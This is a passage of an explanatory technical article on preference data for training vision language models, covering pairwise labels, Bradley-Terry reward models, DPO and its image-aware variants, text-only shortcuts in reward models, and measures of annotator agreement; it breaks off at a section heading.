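# Preference data for vision language models: pairwise labels, annotator disagreement and rankings of several responses

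## How preference labels are used to train vision language models

A vision language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use these models to describe photographs, read charts and documents, and answer questions about pictures. Much of the training consists of copying example answers. A later stage uses preference data, which records which of several responses to the same image and prompt someone judged to be better. The most common form is the pairwise label, where an annotator compares two responses and marks the one they prefer. Developers use these labels to train models to give more accurate, useful and safe answers. But a single label contains very little information, and much recent research is about whether annotators should instead rank several responses at once, correct the mistakes, or write down their reasons.

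### Why imitation is not enough

Most vision language models have three parts. A vision encoder turns the image into a list of vectors, a projection maps those vectors into the space where the language model represents words, and the language model processes the image and prompt as one sequence and writes its answer piece by piece. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes a family of small open-weight models from the company Mistral that have this design, with a 410-million-parameter encoder that stays frozen during training. Some newer designs, described in *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026), drop the separate encoder and map every kind of input into one shared space from the start. The difference matters little for preference training, because both kinds of model assign a probability to any given response, and training can raise or lower that probability.

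After pretraining, supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate good answers to prompts about images, written by people or stronger models, by making those answers more probable. The model learns to follow instructions, but it still tends to hallucinate, which means stating things the image does not support, such as an object that is not there or a wrong count. *RLHF-V* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) reported a human evaluation that found obvious hallucinations in 45.9% of responses from GPT-4V, then the most advanced model of its kind. In the same study, annotators corrected the false passages in another model's answers, and 41% of the corrections concerned objects, 20% positions and about 17% numbers.

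Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, attribute part of the problem to training by imitation. The people who write example answers do not know how much of the image the model can make out. If an answer mentions a detail the model cannot detect, training still rewards the model for stating it, which teaches it to guess. In one example, the image shows a parked motorcycle with nobody on it. When asked for the rider's gender, one imitation-trained model said the rider was a woman and another said a man. After preference training, the model replied that the image showed only a parked motorcycle and gave no indication of the rider's gender.

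Imitation data also lacks bad answers marked as bad. Sun and colleagues used a preference-trained scorer to remove 30%, 50% or 70% of the imitation data, then trained a model on the rest. Its hallucination score hardly changed. They suggest that a model can't learn to identify its own hallucinations without negative feedback, but they also suspect that their scorer was too weak. The test can't show which explanation is right. Preference labels do supply negative examples. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) note in *Direct Preference Optimization* that they are also often easier to collect than expert demonstrations.

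### From a photograph to a label

An invented example makes the steps concrete. A photograph shows four mugs, three blue and one red, under a clock. The prompt is "What is in this picture?", and there are four responses:

- A: "Four mugs, three blue and one red."
- B: "Four mugs stand in a row below a round wall clock. Three are blue, and the one at the right-hand end is green."
- C: "Four mugs stand under a kitchen clock, three blue and one red, and beside them a steel kettle is coming to the boil."
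- D: "A kitchen."

Response A is short and correct. Response B is more detailed but gets one colour wrong. Response C is fluent but mentions a kettle that isn't in the image. Response D is correct but nearly useless.

An annotator sees the photograph, the prompt and two of the responses, and picks one response according to the instructions. Sun and colleagues told their crowdworkers to choose the more honest response if one contained more hallucination than the other, and to consider helpfulness only when neither hallucinated. Under that rule, A beats C because C mentions a kettle that isn't in the photograph, and A beats D because A is more helpful. A also beats B because B wrongly calls the mug green, although someone who wanted a full description might well have chosen B. Choosing between B and C is harder because each contains one false statement, and the annotator has to decide whether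 a wrong colour is a less serious error than a nonexistent kettle.

Each training record leaves out the annotator's reasoning and contains only five fields: the image, the prompt, the two responses, and a number indicating which response the annotator preferred.

### The reward model and the Bradley-Terry formula

There are two main ways to train on such records. The older one uses a reward model, which learns from preference labels to score responses. Developers usually start from a vision language model and replace the layer that predicts the next word with a small "head" that outputs a single number. Even small changes to the head can affect how well the reward model works. *BaseReward* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared heads on VL-RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model's scores match human preferences. A single linear layer scored 71.2%, and two layers with a suitable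 nonlinear function between them scored 76.5%.

The labels contain no scores, only winners, so something has to connect the two. That is the job of the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that one response is preferred. Write $x$ for the image and prompt together, and $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$. Then

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

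where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and C a score of 1. The probability that an annotator prefers A is $e^2/(e^2+e^1)$, or 7.39 divided by 10.11, which is 0.73.

Training makes the labels that annotators actually gave as probable as possible. For a winner $y_w$ and a loser $y_l$, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

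The loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose C, and the larger loss produces a larger correction to the scores. Training repeats this over many thousands of pairs, which is ordinary logistic regression on score differences.

Since the formula uses only the difference between scores, scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 0.73. Adding a constant to all the scores for one image and prompt, and a different constant for the next, changes no predictions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, accordingly calls a reward model a proxy and "not an absolute measurement device". *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) concludes that a score of 0.8 has no stable meaning from one prompt to another. The formula also makes a stronger assumption, that one hidden score per response accounts for every annotator's choices. If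 half the annotators firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B, the best the formula can do is give A and B equal scores, as it would if nobody could tell them apart.

Once trained, the reward model is used in place of the annotators. In reinforcement learning, the vision language model generates responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the model produced by imitation training. Developers also use reward models to label new pairs. In best-of-N sampling, they generate N responses and keep the one the reward model scores highest, without further training the main model.

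### Direct preference optimization

Reinforcement learning of this sort is expensive and often unstable. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced for text-only models, trains on the pairs without a separate reward model. They start from the reinforcement learning problem just described, high reward minus a penalty for drift, and observe that its best solution has a known form. If $\pi$ is the optimal model and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model before preference training, the reward must equal $\beta \log (\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x))$ plus a term that depends only on the image and prompt. That extra term is very hard to compute. But Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between two rewards for the same image and prompt, so the term cancels, and what is left is a loss on the model itself:

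$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big), \qquad s(y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big].$$

Here $s(y)$ is the score that the model implicitly gives a response, and the constant $\beta$ sets how strongly the method resists drift from the starting model. DPO raises the probability of the winner relative to the starting model and lowers that of the loser, with the largest updates on pairs that the model still orders wrongly. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a model that has doubled the probability of A and halved that of C has an implicit score gap of only 0.14. Bradley-Terry turns this gap into a preference probability of 0.53, so the pair still produces a large update. Yu and colleagues applied the method to images by including the picture in $x$.

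While training *Ministral 3*, Mistral sampled two responses at a time from the model and used a text-based reward model to compare them. Mistral then weighted each response by its probability of winning instead of labelling one the winner. The company found that this aligned the models with human preferences significantly better than imitation alone, and better than DPO on a fixed set of pairs.

### From ten thousand labels to a million

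Sun and colleagues say they were the first to train a vision language model with reinforcement learning from human preferences. Their model, LLaVA-RLHF, was trained on about 10,000 human preferences, which cost $3,000 to collect. To make the pairs, they took conversations about images and had the imitation-trained model regenerate the last reply.

Sun and colleagues measured general quality on LLaVA-Bench, where GPT-4 rates answers to open-ended questions, and hallucination on MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 questions they wrote to provoke it. Plain preference training, using ten thousand labels from annotators told to penalize hallucination, raised the smaller of their two models from 86.3 to 93.4 on LLaVA-Bench but left its MMHal-Bench score at 1.8, the same as after imitation training. They attributed this to the model learning that longer answers received higher rewards, whether or not they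 were better grounded in the image. They then gave the reward model written captions of the images to check answers against, and added penalties for length and for wrong answers to questions with a known answer. The MMHal-Bench score improved to 2.1, but because they made these changes together, the comparison does not show which of them reduced hallucination.

Larger sets followed, some of them labelled by people. For *MM-RLHF*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected 120,000 pairs from more than 50 annotators over two months. Human labels are slow and costly to collect, and *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives cost as the reason developers turned to AI feedback, as in the sets VLFeedback and RLAIF-V. The labels in such sets often come from a judge model, which is a general model prompted to choose the better response.

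A typical training set in 2026 combines pairs from several sources. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Matters*, pooled 414,000 pairs from seven existing sets, three labelled by AI and four labelled or checked mostly by people. They then kept the 321,000 pairs on which three judge models all agreed with the original label. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DT2IT-MRM*, trained on 929,000 pairs. They built 337,000 of these by having GPT-5.2 score groups of responses, converted another 133,000 from human judgements about generated pictures, and added cleaned-up pairs from five public sets. Some training sets are much smaller. *Beyond Reward Scoring* (2026) describes training on 30,000 general pairs and 9,369 pairs about safety.

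Preference labels are no longer the only training signal at this stage. When a question has a checkable answer, such as "How many mugs are there?", a rule can grade the response. *ASTERISM* (2026) notes that recent models often combine such rules with rewards from preference models. Even DPO can be used without anyone's preferences. In *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), the preferred responses are the ones with the correct answer. Preferences matter most where no rule applies, such as in requests to describe a photograph.

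### Three senses of "shallow"

Critics of pairwise data have called it shallow, or might, for reasons that are easy to run together and that call for different remedies.

Each label has two possible values, so it conveys at most one bit of information, however long the responses are. The responses that Yu and colleagues' annotators corrected had on average 64 words and between two and three faulty passages. A label that marks such a response as the worse one applies equally to all of its words. In the mug example, a label of "A over B" counts against B's mentions of the clock, the row and the three blue mugs as much as against its mention of the green one, so training needs many more pairs to identify the error.

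Surface features can predict the label. Yu and colleagues divide the difference between a winning and a losing response into the behaviour people prefer, random variation in wording, and a "shallow non-robust bias", meaning features that correlate with winning in the data but play no part in the judgement. Length was such a feature for LLaVA-RLHF, and style can be one too. In *DT2IT-MRM*, Zhang and colleagues point out that when the responses come from a fixed set of models, the stronger models supply most of the winners, and a reward model may learn to recognise their style. In the mug example, a reward model that favoured the shorter answer would correctly rank A over B and A over C without using the photograph, and would fail only on A against D.

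The label also doesn't record why the annotator preferred a response. A beats C because C contains a false statement, and A beats D because D is unhelpful, yet the two labels are identical. Chen and colleagues make the same criticism of the single score that a reward model learns from such labels, which cannot distinguish a failure to perceive the image from a failure to reason about it. The reason is sometimes available during annotation. Sun and colleagues asked annotators first which response had fewer hallucinations and then, only if there was a tie, which was more helpful. The answers showed which criterion had decided the preference, but the training data recorded only the winner.

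## What one pairwise label leaves out, and how it can be learned without the image

A pairwise label omits the annotator's reason and how strongly they preferred one response. Response A is the short correct answer about the mugs, and B calls the red mug green. If an annotator prefers A, the label is "A over B" whether they hesitated for a minute or found B absurd.

The record also doesn't show whether the winner is a good response. "B over C" has the same form as "A over B", although B and C each contain a false statement and a user should get neither. Comparisons of B with C also never contain the words "one red", which the model needs to learn to write. Yu and colleagues make this point about a picture of a clock, where annotators may decide which of two descriptions is better without the correct time appearing anywhere in the data.

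A label carries its full one bit only if both outcomes were equally likely beforehand. If annotators choose the first response with probability $p$, the average information in a label is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

For A against C, the reward model in the earlier example put $p$ at 0.73, so the label carries 0.84 bits. For A against D ("A kitchen."), nearly everyone would choose A, and at $p = 0.99$ the label carries only 0.08 bits. So labels for the pairs that annotators find easiest tend to carry the least information. The 10,000 labels behind LLaVA-RLHF contain at most 10,000 bits of human judgement, or 1,250 bytes, about the size of two hundred words of plain text. The responses, which a model wrote, contain far more information.

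### What many labels can recover

Enough labels can recover the size of the gap. If 100 annotators compared A with C and 73 chose A, the Bradley-Terry model would put the difference between the two scores at $\log(73/27)$, or about 1. With a single annotator, the loss $-\log\sigma(d)$ keeps falling as the gap $d$ grows, so training on that label alone could push the scores apart without limit. In practice, the gap stays limited because the same network also scores similar pairs, some of which received the opposite label, and because developers stop training after a few passes.

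It helps if the pairs vary in how strongly one response is preferred over the other. In *DT2IT-MRM*, Zhang and colleagues criticise two earlier datasets, those behind IXC-2.5-Reward and InternVL2.5-MPO, because most of their preferences are strong. They argue that a reward model trained on such data needs a lot of it and tends to overfit.

Collecting more labels doesn't establish a zero point, because under Bradley-Terry, adding a constant to all the scores for one image and prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences. Even a million labels comparing the four mug responses would determine only the gaps between their scores, not whether all four are excellent or poor. This doesn't affect best-of-N sampling, which only compares responses to the same photograph. But it makes the scores unreliable for a rule such as "show the user nothing that scores below zero", or for sorting photographs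 to find the ones that the model describes badly.

### Which difference earned the preference

The missing reason is harder to recover. Yu and colleagues write their three-part split of the difference between two responses as a sum,

$$Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n,$$

where $Y_p$ is the preferred behaviour, $Y_s$ the shallow bias and $Y_n$ the variation in wording. In "A over C", the wanted behaviour is that A invents no kettle. The shallow part might be that A has 7 words and C has 23. The variation includes the fact that C has a verb where A has none. The label applies to the whole sum and can't show which part earned the preference.

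A larger dataset averages out variation between winners and losers, but not bias. If winners and losers contain verbs about equally often, the influence of verbs averages out with enough labels. But if winners are usually shorter, each new label from the same source reinforces the influence of length.

Yu and colleagues use the equation to organise the problem, but they do not estimate its three parts for any pair. Which part a feature belongs to can also depend on the instructions. For example, brevity is a shallow bias if annotators are supposed to penalise only hallucination, but wanted behaviour if the prompt asked for a one-line caption. To address the problem, they had annotators correct the faulty passages so that the two responses would differ in little else.

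### Preferring the text whatever the picture shows

With images there is another way for the credit to go astray: a model can learn to prefer the winning text regardless of the picture. Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *PEA-DPO*, separate the two possibilities. Let $m$ be the image and $q$ the prompt. The model's margin in favour of the winner is then

$$\underbrace{\log\pi(y_w|q)-\log\pi(y_l|q)}_{\text{from the text alone}} \;+\; \underbrace{\ell(y_w)-\ell(y_l)}_{\text{from the image}}, \qquad \ell(y)=\log\frac{\pi(y|m,q)}{\pi(y|q)}.$$

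Here $\ell(y)$ is how much more probable a response becomes once the model has the image. If the margin for A over C is 3.0 without the photograph and 3.2 with it, the image contributes 0.2 and the wording 3.0. DPO rewards a larger total, whichever part grew. Feng and colleagues also compared a model's internal representations of 200 images with those of the same images with the key content removed. The two sets largely overlapped in the base model, LLaVA, and still did after DPO.

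In *MDPO*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) trained Bunny-v1.0-3B, a small vision language model, on 10,000 preference pairs, then repeated the training with all the images removed. The model trained without images did about as well on MMHal-Bench as the one trained with them, or slightly better.

This result comes from one small model, and ordinary DPO had raised its score only from 2.11 to 2.28 out of six, so the images could account for little improvement. But adding more pairs didn't help ordinary DPO either, as one would expect if it wasn't using the image part of the labels. The effect may depend on the task. *Empowering Reliable Visual-Centric Instruction Following in MLLMs* (2026) compares ways of building DPO data for instructions that involve an image, and the variant with all image inputs removed produced weaker instruction following than the best variant.

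Wang and colleagues' remedy, mDPO, adds pairs in which only the image differs. Write $s(m,y)$ for DPO's implicit score of response $y$ given image $m$, and $m'$ for a damaged copy of the image. The loss is

$$L = -\log\sigma\big(s(m,y_w)-s(m,y_l)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s(m,y_w)-s(m',y_w)\big)-\log\sigma\big(s(m,y_w)-\delta\big).$$

The first term is ordinary DPO. In the middle term, the same response appears on both sides, so its length and style can't distinguish them, and the model can lower the loss only by responding differently to the two images. The last term is an anchor which, with $\delta$ at its default of zero, pushes the good response to become more probable than it was before preference training. Pairs alone don't ensure this, because they constrain only the difference between the two responses. DPO can widen that margin while making the good response less likely, provided that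 the bad one's probability falls faster. Wang and colleagues often saw this happen.

With mDPO, Bunny scored 2.96 on MMHal-Bench, and the share of hallucinated responses fell from 56% under ordinary DPO to 42%. On Object HalBench, which compares the objects named in a description with those in the image, the share of responses with an invented object fell from 44.3% to 27.0%. Removing the image pairs from the loss worsened the results more than removing the anchor did. The larger LLaVA-v1.5-7B gained less on MMHal-Bench, where its score rose from 2.14 to 2.39.

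About half of Bunny's gain over DPO on MMHal-Bench came from one of the benchmark's eight kinds of question, those with a false premise about the image, where the score rose from 1.50 to 4.17. Scores on questions about attributes and surroundings fell slightly. On another benchmark, AMBER, the model named 67.4% of the objects in the picture, compared with 74.1% before. Some of the drop in hallucination may therefore come from saying less.

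### Text-only shortcuts in reward models

The same thing happens when developers train a separate reward model. *The Devil Is in the Details* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2025) used three preference datasets made in different ways. GPT-4V had labelled the responses in VLFeedback. The rejected responses in POVID were good answers with hallucinations deliberately added. RLHF-V contained the human corrections that Yu and colleagues collected. For each dataset, Li and colleagues trained reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter vision language model, with and without the images, and tested them on held-out pairs from the same dataset, again with and without the images. The training and test data shared no images.

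| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback | POVID | RLHF-V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% |
| No | No | 85.4% | 99.5% | 85.5% |
| No | Yes | 86.2% | 99.8% | 84.0% |
| Yes | No | 82.5% | 98.8% | 84.3% |

Without images, accuracy fell by 1.2 points on average. If text alone predicts 85.4% of the labels, the image can add at most 0.60 bits of information about each label. For POVID, the limit is 0.05 bits.

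Being able to predict a label without the image isn't always a fault in the data. Anyone can tell that "A kitchen." is a worse description than A without seeing the photograph, and a preference for helpful answers should be partly visible in the text. Stronger evidence of a problem comes from testing the reward models on each other's datasets. The labels in all three datasets favour faithful and helpful answers, so a model that had learned to recognise such answers should do reasonably well on all of them. Average accuracy fell from 91.4% on the dataset a model was trained on to 68.1% on the others. The model trained on POVID scored 100% on POVID and 47.8% on RLHF-V, slightly below chance.

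To see how much of this came from the text, Li and colleagues used a text-only reward model to split each unfamiliar test set into the pairs it ordered correctly and the pairs it got wrong. The reward models trained with images were on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs the text-only model got wrong than on the others. Some of this gap would exist even if they didn't rely on the text, because the pairs it got wrong probably include the hardest and the mislabelled ones. The gap was 57.5 points in one transfer and 14.2 in another, so it depends heavily on the choice of datasets.

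Length is part of the explanation. The winner was the longer response in 67.8% of RLHF-V pairs, 59.8% of VLFeedback pairs and only 31.5% of POVID pairs, so a rule about length learned from one dataset can be wrong on another. Yet when Li and colleagues balanced the test sets for length, the text-only models lost little accuracy. They found a subtler clue in POVID, where adding hallucinations to a good answer often meant adding details irrelevant to the question, which the reward models had learned to mark down. In RLHF-V, a text-only model still picked out the corrected version 85.5% of the time, although Yu and colleagues had expected corrections to remove shallow bias.

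Li and colleagues' fix keeps the data and changes the weights. During training, a text-only reward model runs beside the main one, and each pair gets the weight

$$\frac{L_{\text{text}}}{L_{\text{text}}+L_{\text{image}}},$$

where the two losses are those of the text-only model and the main model on that pair. If the text-only model has a loss of 1.3 and the main model 0.3, the pair gets a weight of 0.81. If both have a loss of 0.1, it gets 0.5. Pairs that need the image therefore count for more. Accuracy on unfamiliar datasets rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, and accuracy on familiar ones slipped from 91.4% to 90.2%.

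Reweighting also improved the reward model's choice of responses. Li and colleagues had reward models choose the best of 64 responses to questions from MM-Vet, a general test of vision language models. Without selection, the score was 43.4. The ordinary reward model trained on RLHF-V lowered it to 39.9, while the reweighted version raised it to 44.5. Using more data instead helped little, at least for VLFeedback, where 3,000 prompts gave 78.8% on unfamiliar sets and 79,000 gave 79.3%.

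### How the losing response was made

Many of these shortcuts arise before labeling, when someone chooses what to show the annotator. A strong model's style can mark the winning responses, and if a single weak model writes all the losing ones, its habits mark those too.

*DT2IT-MRM* tries to prevent this by having one model write both responses. For each prompt, Zhang and colleagues pick a model at random from a pool of six and sample several responses from it with settings that encourage variety. A pair made from these responses should differ in quality more than in style. If all the responses are good, the same model answers again from a noisy copy of the image to produce a worse one. If all are bad, a stronger model, chosen at random from several, writes a better one using the reference answer. The two responses in such a pair then come from different models, though the preferred responses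 across the dataset don't all share one model's style.

The resulting reward model averaged 80.5% on three benchmarks of human preference, against 75.2% for BaseReward, using about 35% as much data. Zhang and colleagues also changed the scoring, the filtering and the mix of data, so these averages don't isolate the effect of removing the style clue.

Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues (2025), in *VaPR*, go further and create the loser by editing the winner. They give GPT-4o a prompt and a correct answer and ask it to change only the words that matter for the task. For example, "There are four planes visible in the image" becomes "There are six planes visible in the image". They don't give GPT-4o the image, which they consider an advantage because language models handle text more reliably than vision language models handle images. In the mug example, the edited loser for A would be "Four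 mugs, three blue and one green."

VaPR compared its 30,000 pairs with four earlier datasets. The two responses in a VaPR pair differed in length by an average of 3 tokens (the word fragments that models process), against 15 to 27 in the other datasets. Turning one response into the other took 6 word edits on average, against 30 to 97. A model trained on POVID, one of the earlier datasets, soon ranked every training pair correctly, which suggests it had found an easy clue. When the model was trained on the VaPR pairs, its accuracy rose slowly and did not reach 100%.

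Preference training on these pairs raised average scores over ten benchmarks by 6.5% for LLaVA-v1.5 models, 4.0% for Qwen2-VL and 1.5% for Qwen2.5-VL, with smaller gains for better starting models. Imitation training on only the good answers from the same pairs made the models worse, which is fairly good evidence that the gains came from the contrast within each pair.

Zhang and colleagues distrust edited data because they think reward models learn to recognise the marks of editing, as Li and colleagues found with POVID, and then fail on natural responses. VaPR's smaller edits leave fewer marks but may still leave some. VaPR reports that the rejected response was longer in 79% of pairs, by one token on average. A model can use even a gap that small if it nearly always points the same way. Edited pairs also teach only the errors the editor thought of, whereas sampled responses contain the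 errors the model makes.

A third approach uses the shortcut to produce the rejected answer. In *Debiasing Multimodal Large Language Models via Noise-Aware Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) mask the image, let the model answer from the prompt alone, and treat that answer as the rejected one. If the hidden image shows a polar bear and the prompt asks only what colour the bear is, the model is likely to say brown. But sometimes the bear really is brown, and training then penalises a correct answer. To reduce this problem, they use a loss that gives doubtful pairs less influence. They report improvements of about 19% on a test of such biases.

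### Ranking altered images

All of these methods change the responses. mDPO introduced the other option, which is to keep the response and change the image, in its case by cropping at random. If the crop leaves all four mugs in view, response A is as true of the cropped photograph as of the original, and the training pair teaches the model something false. A completely different photograph, by contrast, is too easy to reject. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, 40.7% of Bunny's responses contained an invented object after training with random images, against 27.0% with the best crops.

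*LPOI* (Pesaran zadeh, Oh and Kim, 2025) chooses an object that the good response mentions, such as a red mug, and hides it. An object detector finds the object and draws a box around it. The method masks the whole box, marks the place with a red circle or a similar highlight, and uses another vision language model to check that the good response no longer fits the image. If it still fits, the method tries a different object. It then creates partly masked versions of the image. In a list of five images, the masks cover 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the box.

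The model learns to rank the five images by how probable they make the same response. With $S_k = s(m_k, y_w)$ for the $k$-th of $K$ images, the loss is

$$L_{\text{list}} = -\log\prod_{k=1}^{K}\frac{e^{S_k}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K}e^{S_j}}.$$

This is the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry from pairs to whole rankings. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, first of the complete image from all five, then of the next most complete from the remaining four, and so on. LPOI adds a loss based on this model to the ordinary DPO loss and mDPO's anchor. It requires no labeling beyond the original pair.

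On Object HalBench, 49.7% of LLaVA-v1.5-7B's responses contained an invented object before preference training. Pesaran zadeh and colleagues reduced this to 42.3% with DPO, 30.7% with mDPO and 24.3% with LPOI. On MMHal-Bench, however, LPOI and mDPO tied. With a different model, Idefics2-8B, lengthening the list from three images to five cut the share of responses with invented objects from 7.3% to 5.3% but barely changed the MMHal-Bench score, which went from 2.86 to 2.88. The ranking also rests on the debatable assumption that a description fits an image less well as more of the object is hidden. A half-hidden red mug is still a red mug, and a model that became less likely to say so at each step would match the ranking but describe the image less accurately. Because the list contains copies of one image that a program put in order, these results provide little evidence on whether annotators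 should rank several responses.

Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdaViP*, remove objects altogether. A chain of image models names the objects in the picture, outlines each one, erases it and fills in the background. From the altered copies, the method keeps the one that matches the good response least well. Every training example then has one winner, the good response with the true image, and two losers: the bad response with the true image, and the good response with the altered image. The loss puts all three in one comparison,

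$$L = -\log\frac{e^{s(m,y_w)}}{e^{s(m,y_w)}+e^{s(m,y_l)}+e^{s(m',y_w)}},$$

so whichever loser currently has the higher score gets the larger correction.

Adding image pairs can help or hurt, depending on how they are weighted against the text pairs. Lu and colleagues tested the models on yes-or-no questions from AMBER, where LLaVA-v1.5-7B began at 73.9% accuracy. Ordinary DPO lowered that to 64.8%, and adding image pairs with a fixed, equal weight lowered it further, to 51.8%. The combined loss raised it to 79.9%. They argue that a missing object is easy to spot, so with equal weights the image pairs dominate the early updates and training neglects the harder text pairs.

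On Object HalBench, the share of responses with an invented object fell from 52.2% to 6.3%, compared with 19.9% for DPO. The abstract calls this a 93.7% reduction, but 93.7% is the share of responses without an invented object. On MMHal-Bench, the larger 13-billion-parameter version hallucinated in 34% of its responses, compared with 30% for plain DPO.

There is also a mathematical objection to image pairs. DPO relies on cancelling a term that depends only on the image and prompt. Deng, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Fine-Grained Visual Discrepancies*, point out that it does not cancel when the two sides have different images. If $\beta\log Z(m,q)$ is that term, the correct comparison would be

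$$s(m,y_w)-s(m',y_w)+\beta\log\frac{Z(m,q)}{Z(m',q)},$$

and mDPO simply leaves out the last part, which shifts the target by an unknown amount for each example. The derivation is sound. How much harm the omission does is less clear, since mDPO reduced hallucination in spite of it.

Deng and colleagues avoid the problem by putting both images into one prompt, with an instruction to answer about the first or the second, and comparing two responses to that prompt. The term is then the same on both sides. They also edit a single detail of the image instead of generating a new one, because a generated image differs in lighting and style throughout, and a model can reject it based on those differences alone. The method had the best overall results on five benchmarks, but the edited images also improved other methods, so the gains are partly due to the data.

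Later work continues to narrow the part of the image that is altered. *VEPO* (2026), which addresses hallucination in several languages, blanks only the 20% of image patches that matter most for the question.

### Checks before training

Someone collecting preference data can run most of these tests on a sample before paying for the rest. In the simplest test, the collector trains a small reward model on the prompts and responses alone, tests it on pairs with new images, and compares its accuracy with chance (50%) and with that of the same model given the images. A cheaper version is to ask a few people to guess the labels without seeing the images. There is no agreed accuracy at which a dataset fails, because some preferences really are about the text. If annotators recorded whether hallucination or helpfulness decided each pair, as Sun and colleagues' annotators did, the collector can look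 at the hallucination pairs separately, where high accuracy without the image is much more suspicious. It is also worth testing the reward model on someone else's dataset, since the models in Li and colleagues' study looked fine until they were tested on other datasets.

Changing the image tests whether the trained reward model's preference depends on what the image shows. If the photograph is edited so that the red mug becomes green, response A is wrong about the colour and B is right. A reward model that still prefers A on accuracy is not using the colour of the mug. Collectors can include both versions in the data, with A winning on the original photograph and B on the edited one. Each response then wins once and loses once, so any scorer that ignores the image gets exactly half of these labels right, whatever it has learned about length or style.

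For ordinary pairs, the collector has to match length and style directly, which requires recording which model wrote each response and counting how often each model wins and how often the longer response wins. The direction of a difference matters as well as its size, as the one-token gap in VaPR suggests. If one model keeps winning, or if the longer or shorter response does, the collector can drop pairs until the sides balance and run the text-only test again. Li and colleagues' experience suggests that the labels will often still be predictable from the text alone, probably because of how the losing responses were made.

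A last check is to test what a model learns from training on the data. *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026) describes a version for reinforcement learning that trains one model on the real images and another on plain grey ones, keeps everything else the same, and tests both on real images. On one set of geometry problems, training on grey images recovered much of the gain from real ones. On the study's own visual task it recovered almost none, so the result for one dataset doesn't carry over to another. The study also trained a model on the real images plus captions from which it could read the answers. It earned nearly full reward for accuracy within 30 steps, but when tested with the image alone, it had improved by only 0.120, against 0.323 for the model trained without captions.

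## Measuring how far annotators agree about answers to images

A label that a second annotator would have reversed is a poor guide for training, so people who collect preference data often have several annotators judge the same pairs and report how often they agree. Published agreement rates for answers about images range from 56% to 98%. Much of that variation comes from how researchers count ties, which pairs they include and what they ask the annotators to judge.

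### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

Raw agreement is the share of cases in which two annotators chose the same option. If two people compare responses to 100 photographs and pick the same winner for 77 of them, their raw agreement is 77%. With three annotators, researchers can average over the three possible pairings, or they can report how often all three agree, which gives a lower number for the same data. When there are two options, a two-to-one split contains one agreeing pairing out of three. If $U$ is the share of unanimous cases, the average pairwise agreement is

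$$P = U + \frac{1-U}{3}.$$

So an average of 77% means that all three annotators agree on only 65.5% of the pairs.

Some agreement is luck, since two people flipping coins match half the time. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_k p_1(k)\,p_2(k).$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement, and $p_1(k)$ and $p_2(k)$ are the shares of cases in which the first and second annotator chose option $k$. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If both annotators choose each of two options half the time, chance agreement $p_e$ is 0.5, and 77% raw agreement gives a kappa of (0.77 − 0.5)/0.5, or 0.54. With four equally common options, $p_e$ is 0.25, and the same 77% gives a kappa of 0.69.

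Kappa can be near zero even when raw agreement is high. Suppose two annotators compare a full description with a curt one, such as "A kitchen.", for each of 100 photographs. Each prefers the full description for 95 photographs and the curt one for five, but they never both prefer the curt one for the same photograph. They therefore agree on 90% of the pairs. Chance agreement is $0.95^2 + 0.05^2$, or 0.905, so kappa is about −0.05. Both annotators usually prefer full descriptions, but they don't agree on when a curt one is better.

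Kappa also depends on how the labels are coded. If the two responses appear in random order and the analyst records "left" or "right" instead of "full" or "curt", each side wins about half the time. Chance agreement then falls to 0.5, and the same 100 judgements give a kappa of 0.80. Both values are valid. The higher one shows that the annotators are responding to something they share, while the lower one, from the "full" or "curt" labels, shows that a preference for the full description accounts for all of their agreement. A collector worried about shortcuts should calculate both.

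Krippendorff's alpha works with disagreement instead:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if someone shuffled all the labels among all the cases. For two annotators and a large sample it usually comes out close to kappa. Its advantage is that it allows any number of annotators and tolerates gaps, so it suits projects where some pairs have two labels and others three.

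Alpha can also count some disagreements as worse than others. For example, two annotators might label 100 pairs and agree on 77. On 18 pairs, one picks a winner and the other calls a tie, and on the remaining 5 they pick opposite winners. Ties make up 20% of all labels, and the rest are divided evenly between the two responses. The nominal version of alpha treats every mismatch alike and gives 0.64. A version that places a tie halfway between the two wins and squares the distances gives 0.76, because most of the mismatches are small. An alpha for preference labels is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version the researchers used.

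### Agreement about which answer is better

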